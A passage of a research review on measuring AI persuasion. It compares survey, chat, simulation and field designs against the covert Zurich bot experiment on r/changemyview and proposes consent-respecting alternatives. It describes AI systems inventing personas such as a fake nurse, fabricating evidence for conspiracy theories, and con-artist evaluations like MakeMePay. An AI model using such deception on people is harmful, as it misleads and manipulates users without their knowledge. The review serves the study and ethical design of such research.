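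The covert experiment on r/changemyview removed both kinds of awareness. To find out how much the secrecy changed the results, the researchers would also have needed to test their system on informed volunteers, and they did not report doing so.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. In a survey, volunteers read an AI-labeled argument for the driving charge, and their support rises by 10 points compared with a control group. In the table, conditions change one at a time until the survey has become an ordinary social media feed.

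| Condition | Effect (invented) | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in a labelled survey | 10.0 points | |
| Ordinary users replace the volunteers | 8.0 points | Volunteering: +2.0 |
| They do not know about the study | 7.0 points | Awareness of the study: +1.0 |
| They do not know that an AI wrote the message | 8.0 points | Awareness of the AI: −1.0 |
| They can scroll past, and nine in ten do | 0.8 points | Attention: +7.2 |

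The survey overstates the effect by 9.2 points, mostly because everyone in it had to read the message. Hiding the AI makes the message more persuasive in this example, which narrows the gap.

The order of the steps changes how much of the gap each one accounts for, but not the total. If the option to scroll past came first, it would cut the effect from 10 points to 1, and attention would account for 9 points of the gap instead of 7.2. The other parts would shrink to a tenth of their size, because an AI label makes no difference to someone who never reads the message. Any estimate of how much one part matters therefore depends on what is assumed about the others.

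An average of 0.8 points can also reflect a large effect on a few people. Here, a tenth of users read the message and moved by 8 points, which might be enough to decide a close local vote.

### Who takes part

Many people who start a persuasion study never finish it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief they held, then had the LLM GPT-4o argue against it. They recruited 8,274 people from an online panel, of whom 1,997 finished, and analysed 955 who met their criteria. About 45% of those assigned to a version of the conversation dropped out.

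As a check on their main comparison, the researchers assumed that the conversation had no effect on people who left. Under that assumption, the average change can depend on who stays. If 45% of people leave, a 10-point average change among those who finish is only a 5.5-point average change among everyone who started.

Most people also never choose to talk to a chatbot that will dispute their beliefs. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments on 1,514 American adults who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with a chatbot lowered their confidence in those theories by about seven points out of 100 compared with a control group. The researchers said the difficulty would be getting people to engage with it willingly. This limits a public information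 service much more than a propagandist, whose bots can reply to people who never asked to hear from them.

Differences among the people who do answer surveys seem to matter less. In 2018 the political scientists Alexander Coppock, Thomas Leeper and Kevin Mullinix compared 27 survey experiments run on both national samples and cheaper online ones, and found broadly similar effects in both. But everyone in both kinds of sample had agreed to answer a survey, so the comparison cannot show how the message would have affected people who always refuse. Some of them may refuse because they distrust researchers, and may distrust the message too.

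### Knowing about the study

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and try to help, which psychologists call a demand effect. In 2019 Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested for it by repeating five survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and telling some of them what the researchers expected. This did not change the results, and even paying people to respond as the researchers hoped did not consistently change them.

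A participant might still pretend to be persuaded, out of politeness or to end an argument. To check for this, Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, recruited 811 Americans for a six-minute chat about US support for Ukraine. They spoke with either a chatbot that argued for a moderate position or a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points relative to the neutral one.

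About a month later, he invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated survey. It came from a different researcher account, had a new design, and hid the question about Ukraine among others. About 70% of the original participants took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. People who had only pretended to agree in December would have had little reason to keep pretending in January for what seemed to be different researchers.

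The disguised survey tested whether people had reported their views honestly, but not whether knowing about the study had made them more open to persuasion. A person who has agreed to a six-minute political discussion may listen more patiently than one who gets an unexpected reply while arguing online, and the change of mind that follows can be sincere.

Walter's comparison group may also have enlarged the measured effect. He instructed the neutral chatbot to make people feel validated and more confident in their views. If it succeeded, part of the difference between the groups came from the neutral chatbot entrenching people's views, and the other chatbot's effect would have been smaller compared with people who had no conversation.

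Being asked about a belief can change it too. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024), people on average became less sure of a conspiracy theory after being prompted to reflect on it, whether or not they talked to the chatbot. In a study that only compares beliefs before and after a conversation, this change would be counted as persuasion. Every group in Boissin and colleagues' study had a debunking conversation, so their figures for the overall fall in belief may include some of this effect. Their comparison between kinds of conversation is more reliable, because everyone had to describe and rate a belief.

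Evidence from social media is more about what people post than what they believe. Koustuv Saha and colleagues' *Observer Effect in Social Media Use* (2024), which the Zurich researchers cited, compared people's Facebook activity before and after they joined a study. After enrolling, some people posted less than expected and others posted more. This supports the Zurich researchers' worry that observation changes behaviour online, but it does not show that observed people are easier or harder to persuade.

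### Knowing that the speaker is an AI

Researchers have tested this part of the gap most often, because they can hide the AI from people who have agreed to take part in a study. Much of the interest began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which did not hide the AI. In that study, GPT-4 Turbo argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

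*Science*, which published the study, later attached an expression of concern to it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. They told the journal that correcting the analysis did not change the direction, statistical significance or substantive size of the results. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues deposited what they described as the final corrected data. With these data, the main analyses included 2,044 participants and the reduction was still about 20%.

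Those corrected figures come from the researchers themselves, but the results have some outside support. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced them in two independent experiments, so the errors do not seem to threaten the main finding. The finding does not show whether people were persuaded by the arguments or by their trust that a machine would be impartial.

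Boissin and colleagues tested whether awareness matters by telling some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". They also varied whether the LLM wrote in a human-like style. Participants' confidence in their beliefs fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other doubtful beliefs, such as pseudoscientific claims. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

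One weakness is that "expert" does not have to mean a human. In written comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The label still made no significant difference when the researchers excluded those who had detected the AI.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result from a similar experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Every participant's partner was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but the researchers told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the claim that it was human believable, they added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours.

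Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points when the chat partner was labeled an AI and 13 points when it was labeled a human. It rose by about 1 point in a control group that chatted about the fire service. Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to work better because they thought people would see a machine as neutral and feel less embarrassed about backing down. Instead, participants rated the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening. Goel had also found a supposed human expert more persuasive than an AI. Expertise probably does not explain Ballot and colleagues' result, since their supposed human was a student or a trainee, with little authority on vaccines.

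But the researchers had excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. By a rough calculation, this was a third of those who completed the human-label version. If the doubters changed their minds only as much as the AI-label group did, including them would reduce the advantage of the human label from about six points to four. If they did not change their minds at all, it would fall to less than two. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they may have kept the most gullible participants.

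The exclusions cannot be the whole explanation, because Boissin and colleagues still found no difference when they too left out people who saw through the label. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may have become warier of AI between the two studies, and that people care more about who is speaking when the subject is their health. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes similar findings from other health studies, in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this.

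Labeling a short written argument as AI-generated seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four less familiar policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some messages were labeled as written by AI, some were labeled as written by a human, and some had no label. Support for the policies moved by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift.

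| Experiment | Participants | What people read or discussed | AI label compared with human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues | 955 | Two rounds on a conspiracy theory or other doubtful belief | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | 554 | Three rounds on a COVID-19 conspiracy theory | 5.9 points less persuasive |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 | One message on a less familiar policy | 1.0 point less persuasive, not significant |

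The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues found no significant difference, but it does not rule out an effect of the AI label. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points less persuasion with the AI label to 0.8 points more. A 2.9-point reduction would be nearly a third of the average effect. Older participants did react worse to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points.

The group that saw no label is also informative, because most online text has none. In that group, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. People on r/changemyview had more reason to assume a human author, because the forum bans undisclosed AI text. Comparing the AI label with the human label therefore reflects conditions on the forum more closely than comparing the AI label with no label.

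### Labels on invented testimony

The label experiments mostly tested honest arguments. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages by hand, and a sound argument about college sport remains sound when readers learn who wrote it. The Zurich bots, however, often relied on invented personal stories. If the supposed emergency nurse's comment on the driving age had carried an AI label, readers would have known that the nurse didn't exist.

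Images are a closer comparison, because people often treat a picture as evidence that something happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A label on a false life story could plausibly have at least as much effect. Gallegos and colleagues also expect that labels may matter more if AI persuasion becomes more personal or imitates human appeals.

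A study that honestly labels its bots probably understates how persuasive bots with invented identities can be. The label experiments cannot show by how much, because none randomised both the label and the invented life story.

### Warnings about the AI

People who know they are talking to an AI may also respond differently if they think it is working against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

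Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version also mentioned possible political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. A control group saw a blank screen.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points in the control group and by 0.86 points after the stronger warning. The warning therefore cut the persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view was 22% with the warning, compared with 34% in the control group. Warned participants wrote more and argued back more, rather than simply losing interest.

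The warning was about political bias, and everyone in the experiment already knew that the speaker was ChatGPT, so the result does not show what happens when people learn that an unnamed commenter is a bot. It is more relevant to consent forms, because an honest form for a study of manipulation would also give people a reason to argue back. If the form had a similar effect, a study that found a 7-point change would underestimate the change in unwarned people by nearly 3 points.

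The warned participants still changed their minds a good deal. Knowing what the speaker was and having a reason to distrust it reduced the effect by only about a quarter. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that experiments on informed people can reveal almost nothing about AI persuasion.

### Having to pay attention

Survey participants have to get past the message to finish the survey, and researchers often exclude inattentive participants. Walter, for example, removed anyone who failed an attention check before the conversation. The debunking conversations about Trump and Kirk lasted almost seven minutes on average, longer than most people would spend on an unsolicited comment from a stranger.

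In experiments described in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson made some participants watch partisan television news and let others switch to entertainment. The news had weaker effects on the people who could switch, partly because many of them did.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess the persuasion risks large language model chatbots pose to democratic societies*, applied the same reasoning to LLMs. In two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had been exposed to them. The researchers estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of getting voters to talk to one, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. They added that traditional methods were much easier to scale.

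Field experiments on election campaigns also tend to find much smaller effects than surveys like the one Gallegos and colleagues ran. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Attention explains only part of this difference, because most voters have firm views about the parties, whereas Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which people would be open to persuasion.

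To measure the attention gap properly, researchers would have to show the same message to survey participants and to comparable people in an ordinary feed, then ask both groups the same question later. Comparing unrelated surveys and field experiments can't isolate the effect of attention, because the topic, the audience and the way each team measured opinion can also affect the results.

### Which way the bias runs

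Studies with consent probably overstate by a wide margin how much messages in a feed persuade people. Most people ignore most of what they scroll past, and none of the evidence on labels or warnings suggests that hiding the AI's involvement could increase persuasion enough to make up for that. If nine in ten people ignore a message, the rest would have to be ten times as persuadable as the survey participants for the average effect to match.

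People who post on r/changemyview have asked for arguments and usually read the direct replies, so they should pay about as much attention as participants in a study with consent. The main remaining difference is that they don't know about the AI or the study. By Ballot and colleagues' figures, hiding the AI could nearly double the persuasive effect on a sensitive subject, while the experiments by Boissin and Gallegos suggest little change on other subjects. A study with consent could well understate the effect in this setting, especially if the real bots invent life stories.

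The effect of knowing about the study is the least certain. People seem to report their opinions fairly honestly to researchers, but few studies have measured whether joining a study makes them listen more openly or more warily. This was the only kind of awareness that the Zurich researchers needed a covert experiment to remove. They could have hidden the AI from volunteers, as Ballot and colleagues did with people who had agreed in advance to studies involving deception.

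If people who consent to a study are more attentive than others, this raises the measured effect of both AI and human persuaders. The 2026 experiment that compared AI with expert human persuaders can therefore be a better guide to which is more persuasive than to how many people either would persuade outside the study.

The four-part formula also assumes that both settings use the same message, but researchers who obtain consent usually test milder ones. Walter checked his chatbots' arguments for accuracy, and DiGiuseppe and Robison told theirs to be truthful. Real manipulators can lie, choose frightening subjects and return to the same person for weeks, while most of these studies tested a single short conversation. A survey can therefore overstate the effect of one honest message in a feed while understating the effect a determined liar could have on someone who keeps replying.

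## Which designs come close to real conditions while respecting consent?

Researchers can get people's consent and still hide which speaker is an AI, let people ignore a message, or expose them to false arguments. No single design does all of this, but researchers have already carried out at least one study with most of the designs. The least intrusive designs involve no live debate with a member of the public.

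### Archived debates

The moderators of r/changemyview pointed to a test by OpenAI as an alternative to the Zurich experiment. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a safety report on one of the company's models, describes the test. OpenAI collected old posts and persuasive replies that people had written to them, then had its models write replies to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

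OpenAI used 3,000 of these grades to estimate how likely a randomly chosen AI reply was to outscore a randomly chosen human one. The estimate was about 80% to 90% for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI did not consider this clearly superhuman, a term it reserved for results well above 95%.

OpenAI's comparison is fairer than the Zurich team's in one respect, because it used human replies that OpenAI considered persuasive, while the Zurich baseline included all replies, even hurried ones. But OpenAI did not explain how it chose the human replies, and its models may have seen some of the threads during training.

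The evaluators were also not the people the replies were meant to persuade. In one post, a user argues that guests should take off their shoes by default. An evaluator who has never cared about shoes can give a reply full marks without changing his mind. The test therefore measures how persuasive an argument looks to a third person. OpenAI reused public posts without asking the users who wrote them, but the ethical harm is small because it did not try to influence those users.

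OpenAI seems to have stopped using the test to decide whether models are safe to release. On 15 April 2025, eleven days before the moderators told their users about the Zurich experiment, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the company's process for tracking dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer specifically evaluate how persuasive its models are. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the r/changemyview test by name, so the company may still run it privately.

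### Simulated targets

Researchers can avoid human subjects by having one LLM persuade another. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. A version of o3-mini without safety measures got a payment in 79% of conversations but only 9% of the available money, or about $11 per payment. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without GPT-4o guessing what the word is. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*.

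These tests are cheap, and researchers can repeat them thousands of times without harming anyone. But people may be harder or easier to trick than GPT-4o.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated targets with real ones. Volunteers debated with GPT-5 and rated their agreement with a claim after each of its messages. The researchers then sorted 84 people by how their ratings moved. About half had barely changed their minds, while the rest moved a good deal early on and then drifted partway back.

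The researchers then built a simulated target that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs. In a conversation about the claim "social media are making people stupid", it might also have a belief about whether short videos reduce attention spans. Software splits each incoming message into separate points and raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs they affect. An LLM then writes the target's reply. Another LLM scored how human the conversations and ratings looked, from 0 to 100. Real participants scored 80, the new target 81, and an ordinary LLM playing the target 65.

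An LLM judge may miss important differences, and a simulated conversation can look human without matching what any particular person would do. Moore and colleagues also found that the choice of simulated target affected which LLM persuaders performed best. Their human participants knew they were in a study, so even a simulation that copied them perfectly would include any effect of that knowledge and could not show how an unsuspecting forum user would react.

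Simulations are more useful for preparing a study than for replacing it. A team could run a few hundred simulated debates first and remove any instructions that lead the AI to invent a rape or insult a religious group.

### Chats with a hidden partner

The most thorough study of live debate with consent is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute first released in June 2026. In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. Participants gave informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

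Human persuaders and AI models were online at the same time, and software randomly matched each arriving participant with one or the other. In the first three experiments, participants rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

The human persuaders had a strong incentive to try hard, because the top performers among the debaters, the canvassers and the best laypeople won up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

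| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the AIs to roughly the debaters' message length and reply speed. The unrestricted AI beat debaters who had received extra coaching by 4.1 points, but the restricted AI tied with them.

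This restriction also bears on how well the study hid the AI. Many participants probably guessed they were talking to an AI, since few people can write 300 words in a second. Participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one. On r/changemyview, a bot can wait before posting a long comment, so nobody sees how quickly it was written. Human users there can also spend an hour on a reply, unlike the debaters. A forum therefore differs from both versions of the chat, and a bot's lead there could be larger or smaller.

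In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The sum was small and came from the researchers, but a donation is harder to explain as politeness than a questionnaire answer.

The researchers could also send the participants a follow-up questionnaire, which covert experimenters could hardly do without revealing themselves. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

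The remaining ethical problem is false information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Some models were far less accurate than the human persuaders, and participants could hardly tell. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The paper's main text does not mention correcting the inaccurate claims afterwards. Participants had agreed to a conversation, but some may have left with false beliefs about British policy.

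### Harmful persuasion with a corrective debriefing

Researchers can study deliberately false arguments if they warn people first and correct the claims afterwards. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that took this approach with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An LLM then argued either for or against it, and in three of the experiments the researchers allowed it to invent evidence. The consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and participants knew they were talking to an AI.

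In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, the ordinary version raised it by 11.9 points. When the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory.

In the debriefing, participants whom the AI had tried to convince first read that it might have used fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a second LLM, which had access to the whole earlier conversation and rebutted each false claim in it.

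The correction more than undid the average effect. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to about 6 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in the second, to about 3 points below. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the AI argued for the theory, then fell to 10% after the correction.

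These results are encouraging, but participants gave the last rating straight after the correction, and the paper's main text reports no follow-up. Someone who has just read that an AI misled them may feel obliged to give a low rating. Although the average rating ended below its starting point, some participants may have stayed above theirs. The false arguments also raised belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed, and the researchers did not measure those beliefs again after the debriefing.

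A debriefing may also fail to undo a false impression. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Even after being told this, people given high scores still thought they were better at the task than people given low scores did. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how such impressions survive a correction. A debriefing about an AI's false claims could include a similar explanation. A disguised survey like the one Walter used a month after his chatbot experiment would be a good way to check whether the correction lasted.

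Costello and colleagues also protected people outside the study. They wanted to know whether the conversations would change what participants shared online, so they asked participants to write imaginary posts and say how likely they would be to publish them. This made the study less realistic, because people do not always do what they predict, but it kept the invented evidence off social media.

### Authorised deception

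One compromise is to deceive only people who have agreed to be deceived. David Wendler and Franklin Miller, bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, made a prominent case for this kind of consent in 2004. The main worry is that the warning will change the result. In 2010 the pain researchers Andrea Martin and Joel Katz tested whether it changes the placebo effect. They told only some volunteers beforehand that the study description was inaccurate in some respects, and the placebo relieved pain about equally in both groups.

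That is one experiment on pain, and people told to expect some deception may be more suspicious of an argument than of a cream or a pill. Researchers can reduce this suspicion by separating the agreement from the study. Ballot and colleagues recruited people who had already agreed, in general, to studies involving deception, but many participants still doubted that their partner was human.

Authorised deception is the best available way to measure the effect of an invented life story. Volunteers could read the same argument with or without a claim that its author was a nurse, then learn that the nurse did not exist. They would still know they were in a study, and researchers would have to decide which lies a general agreement covers. Someone who has agreed to "some inaccurate information" may not have expected a false account of child abuse.

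### Volunteers' own feeds

Most surveys and chats make people pay attention, which is probably the largest source of error in using them to study messages in a feed. A browser extension, a small program that changes how web pages appear, can avoid this. Volunteers install it and use social media as usual, free to scroll past anything.

In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in *Science* an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. With the users' consent, a browser extension reordered their feeds for ten days. An LLM identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved these posts up for some users and down for others. This changed how warmly users felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

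The researchers did not need the platform's cooperation, and only the volunteers saw an altered feed. A study of AI persuasion could use the same method to insert AI-written comments that only the volunteer can see. This would be a big advantage over a public thread, because no other reader would take the supposed emergency nurse for a real person.

The method has limits. A desktop browser extension does not affect phone apps. Other users cannot see an inserted comment, so they cannot object to it or point out mistakes, as they might on a forum. If the volunteer replies to the comment, the software must keep the reply private too, or real users will see half a conversation. The extension also reads posts by the volunteer's friends, who have not consented, so researchers should process those posts on the volunteer's computer where possible and store very little.

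### Purpose-built platforms

Researchers can also build a small social network and invite volunteers to use it. A team at Cornell University did this with Truman, a simulated network in which software plays all the other users. In the team's cyberbullying experiment, published in 2018, participants thought they were trying out a new site for sharing pictures of food. The team could watch how people reacted to a bully without any real person being bullied.

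In 2024 researchers at the University of Notre Dame put LLMs on a private copy of Mastodon, an open-source social network similar to Twitter. The bots used ten invented personas and discussed politics with human volunteers, who knew that some accounts were bots but not which ones. The volunteers correctly identified accounts as human or bot only 42% of the time. The choice of persona affected their guesses much more than the choice of LLM.

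The Notre Dame study measured whether participants could detect bots, not whether the bots changed their opinions, but it shows that researchers can study bots with invented lives in a group conversation without deceiving outsiders. Everyone who could read the comments had agreed to take part, so a false story could not reach a survivor who had never heard of the study.

Participants on such platforms lack the attachment people have to a real community. A regular user of r/changemyview may care about her reputation there and recognise other regulars, but she has no such history on a site that will close in two weeks. Volunteers who know that bots are present may also spend much of their time trying to spot them.

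### Agreement with a community

Researchers who need a real community can ask the people who run it. J. Nathan Matias did this with the moderators of r/science, a Reddit forum that then had about 13 million subscribers. They randomly chose discussions in which to display the forum's rules at the top. In those discussions, newcomers' comments were about eight percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and newcomers' participation rose by 70% on average. Matias published the results in 2019.

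This field experiment involved ordinary users who had not consented individually, but it raised little concern because the message was true, the moderators could have posted it anyway, and nobody pretended to be someone else. The design would suit a comparison of two kinds of label for AI comments. The moderators' agreement alone would not justify hidden bots, since it is doubtful that moderators can consent to deception on each user's behalf.

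Sen and colleagues take standards from medical trials, in which riskier studies require more public consultation. Researchers should explain the purpose and method, change the design in response to feedback, and share the results openly. A brief exchange with moderators might therefore be enough for a test of posted rules, but a test of hidden AI persuasion would also need a discussion with users.

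### Debriefing at scale

Researchers who do not ask each person for consent beforehand can at least write to everyone afterwards. In 2022 Jonathan Zong and Matias described Bartleby, software that automates this for studies of social media users. It messages participants a link to a page that explains the study, shows them what data the researchers collected and lets them have it removed.

For the Zurich experiment, this would have meant messaging about 1,500 original posters. The researchers could have automated the messages, as they did the replies. Some posters would not have opened the message, and other readers of the threads would not have received one.

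A right to withdraw data can also distort the results. If 20 of the roughly 29 people who gave deltas in the personalised condition had withdrawn out of embarrassment, its success rate would have fallen from 18% to about 6%. Researchers can partly address this by reporting how many people withdrew from each condition. The loss of precision is acceptable because participants should have had this choice at the start.

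### A consented version of the Zurich study

A team studying how well LLMs persuade people on r/changemyview could combine several of these methods. It would first show the moderators its full plan, including sample replies, and ask for an exception to the ban on undisclosed AI text. If they refused, the team could invite forum members to a site built for the study.

If they agreed, a post at the top of the forum would invite adult members to join a pool of volunteers. The consent form might read: "In the next six months, an AI may reply to a thread you start. A week later, we will tell you which reply it was. The AI will not invent an identity or personal experiences." People could leave the pool at any time.

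When a volunteer started a thread, software would screen out sensitive subjects such as sexual violence, bereavement and mental illness. It would then randomly assign the thread to one of four groups:

- an AI reply based only on the post
- an AI reply that also uses facts the volunteer has supplied for this purpose
- a reply by a person the researchers have recruited
- no added reply.

The last two groups would supply the comparisons the Zurich experiment lacked, one with human writers who could not choose which posts they answered and one with no intervention. Volunteers would also privately rate their view from 0 to 100 when they posted, a few days later and after a month, so the researchers would not have to rely on deltas.

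Other users of the forum would not have joined the pool, so every volunteer's thread, in all four groups, would carry a tag warning that it might contain an AI comment. The tag would not reveal which threads had a bot. After a week, the researchers would label the AI's comment publicly, explain the study to the volunteer, correct any errors in the comment and offer to delete the data. Each volunteer would receive at most one AI reply, because the disclosure would put them on guard against a second.

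If a volunteer asked whether a comment came from an AI, the researchers would answer truthfully. They should still include that thread in the main analysis, because excluding it would skew the sample toward less suspicious participants.

By a rough calculation, the study would need around 1,550 volunteers who each start a thread, which is slightly more threads than the Zurich archive contains. In earlier years, 47% of original posters gave a delta, and an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 57% would require about 390 threads in each of the four groups. Recruiting that many volunteers might take a year or more. The private ratings would probably need fewer people, because they record small changes that a delta misses.

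The study would lose some realism because participants would know they might meet an AI. Some would read every reply suspiciously, and the tag might make other users suspicious too. The researchers could learn something about the effect of this awareness by randomly varying how long volunteers wait before receiving an AI reply. If those who received one in the first week reacted differently from those who received one in the fifth month, when they may have half forgotten the study, the difference would suggest how much awareness matters.

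The volunteers might also differ from other users. People who dislike AI would probably decline to take part, and they may be the hardest for an AI to persuade. The researchers could compare how often volunteers and non-volunteers had previously given deltas, but equal rates would not prove that the two groups would react alike to a bot.

The study could not measure the effect of invented survivors, counsellors or nurses, but neither could the Zurich experiment. A separate experiment, in which participants agree beforehand that they may be deceived and are told afterwards what was false, would measure that effect better and keep the false stories off the forum.

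The table compares the designs. Realism here means how closely each resembles an unannounced bot in a public discussion.

| Design | Consent | Deception | Realism | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived debates | Evaluators agree; authors of old posts usually do not | None | Low: evaluators judge other people's debates | Reuse of people's posts |
| Simulated targets | No human subjects | None | Low: LLMs may not react like people | Wrong conclusions about people |
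| Chats with a hidden partner | Individual | Identity of the partner withheld | Moderate: live debate, but paid attention | False claims left uncorrected |
| Harmful persuasion with debriefing | Individual, with a warning | False arguments | Moderate: dishonest tactics, but a known AI | Beliefs that survive the correction |
| Authorised deception | Individual, to unspecified deception | False identities or purposes | Moderate: participants may be suspicious | Distress at lies they did not expect |
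| Browser extension | Individual | None, or comments that only the volunteer sees | High for feeds, lower for group debate | Privacy of the volunteer's contacts |
| Purpose-built platform | Everyone on the platform | Possible invented users | Moderate to high: group debate without a real community | Distress among volunteers |
| Community agreement | Moderators or a user vote | None in the r/science study | High | Users who would have refused |
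| Debriefing at scale, without prior consent | None beforehand; data can be withdrawn | Possible | High | Harm before disclosure; readers nobody can contact |
| Consented Zurich study | Moderators and each original poster | Timing and authorship of one reply withheld | Fairly high: real threads, but alert volunteers | Other readers see an AI comment before its label |
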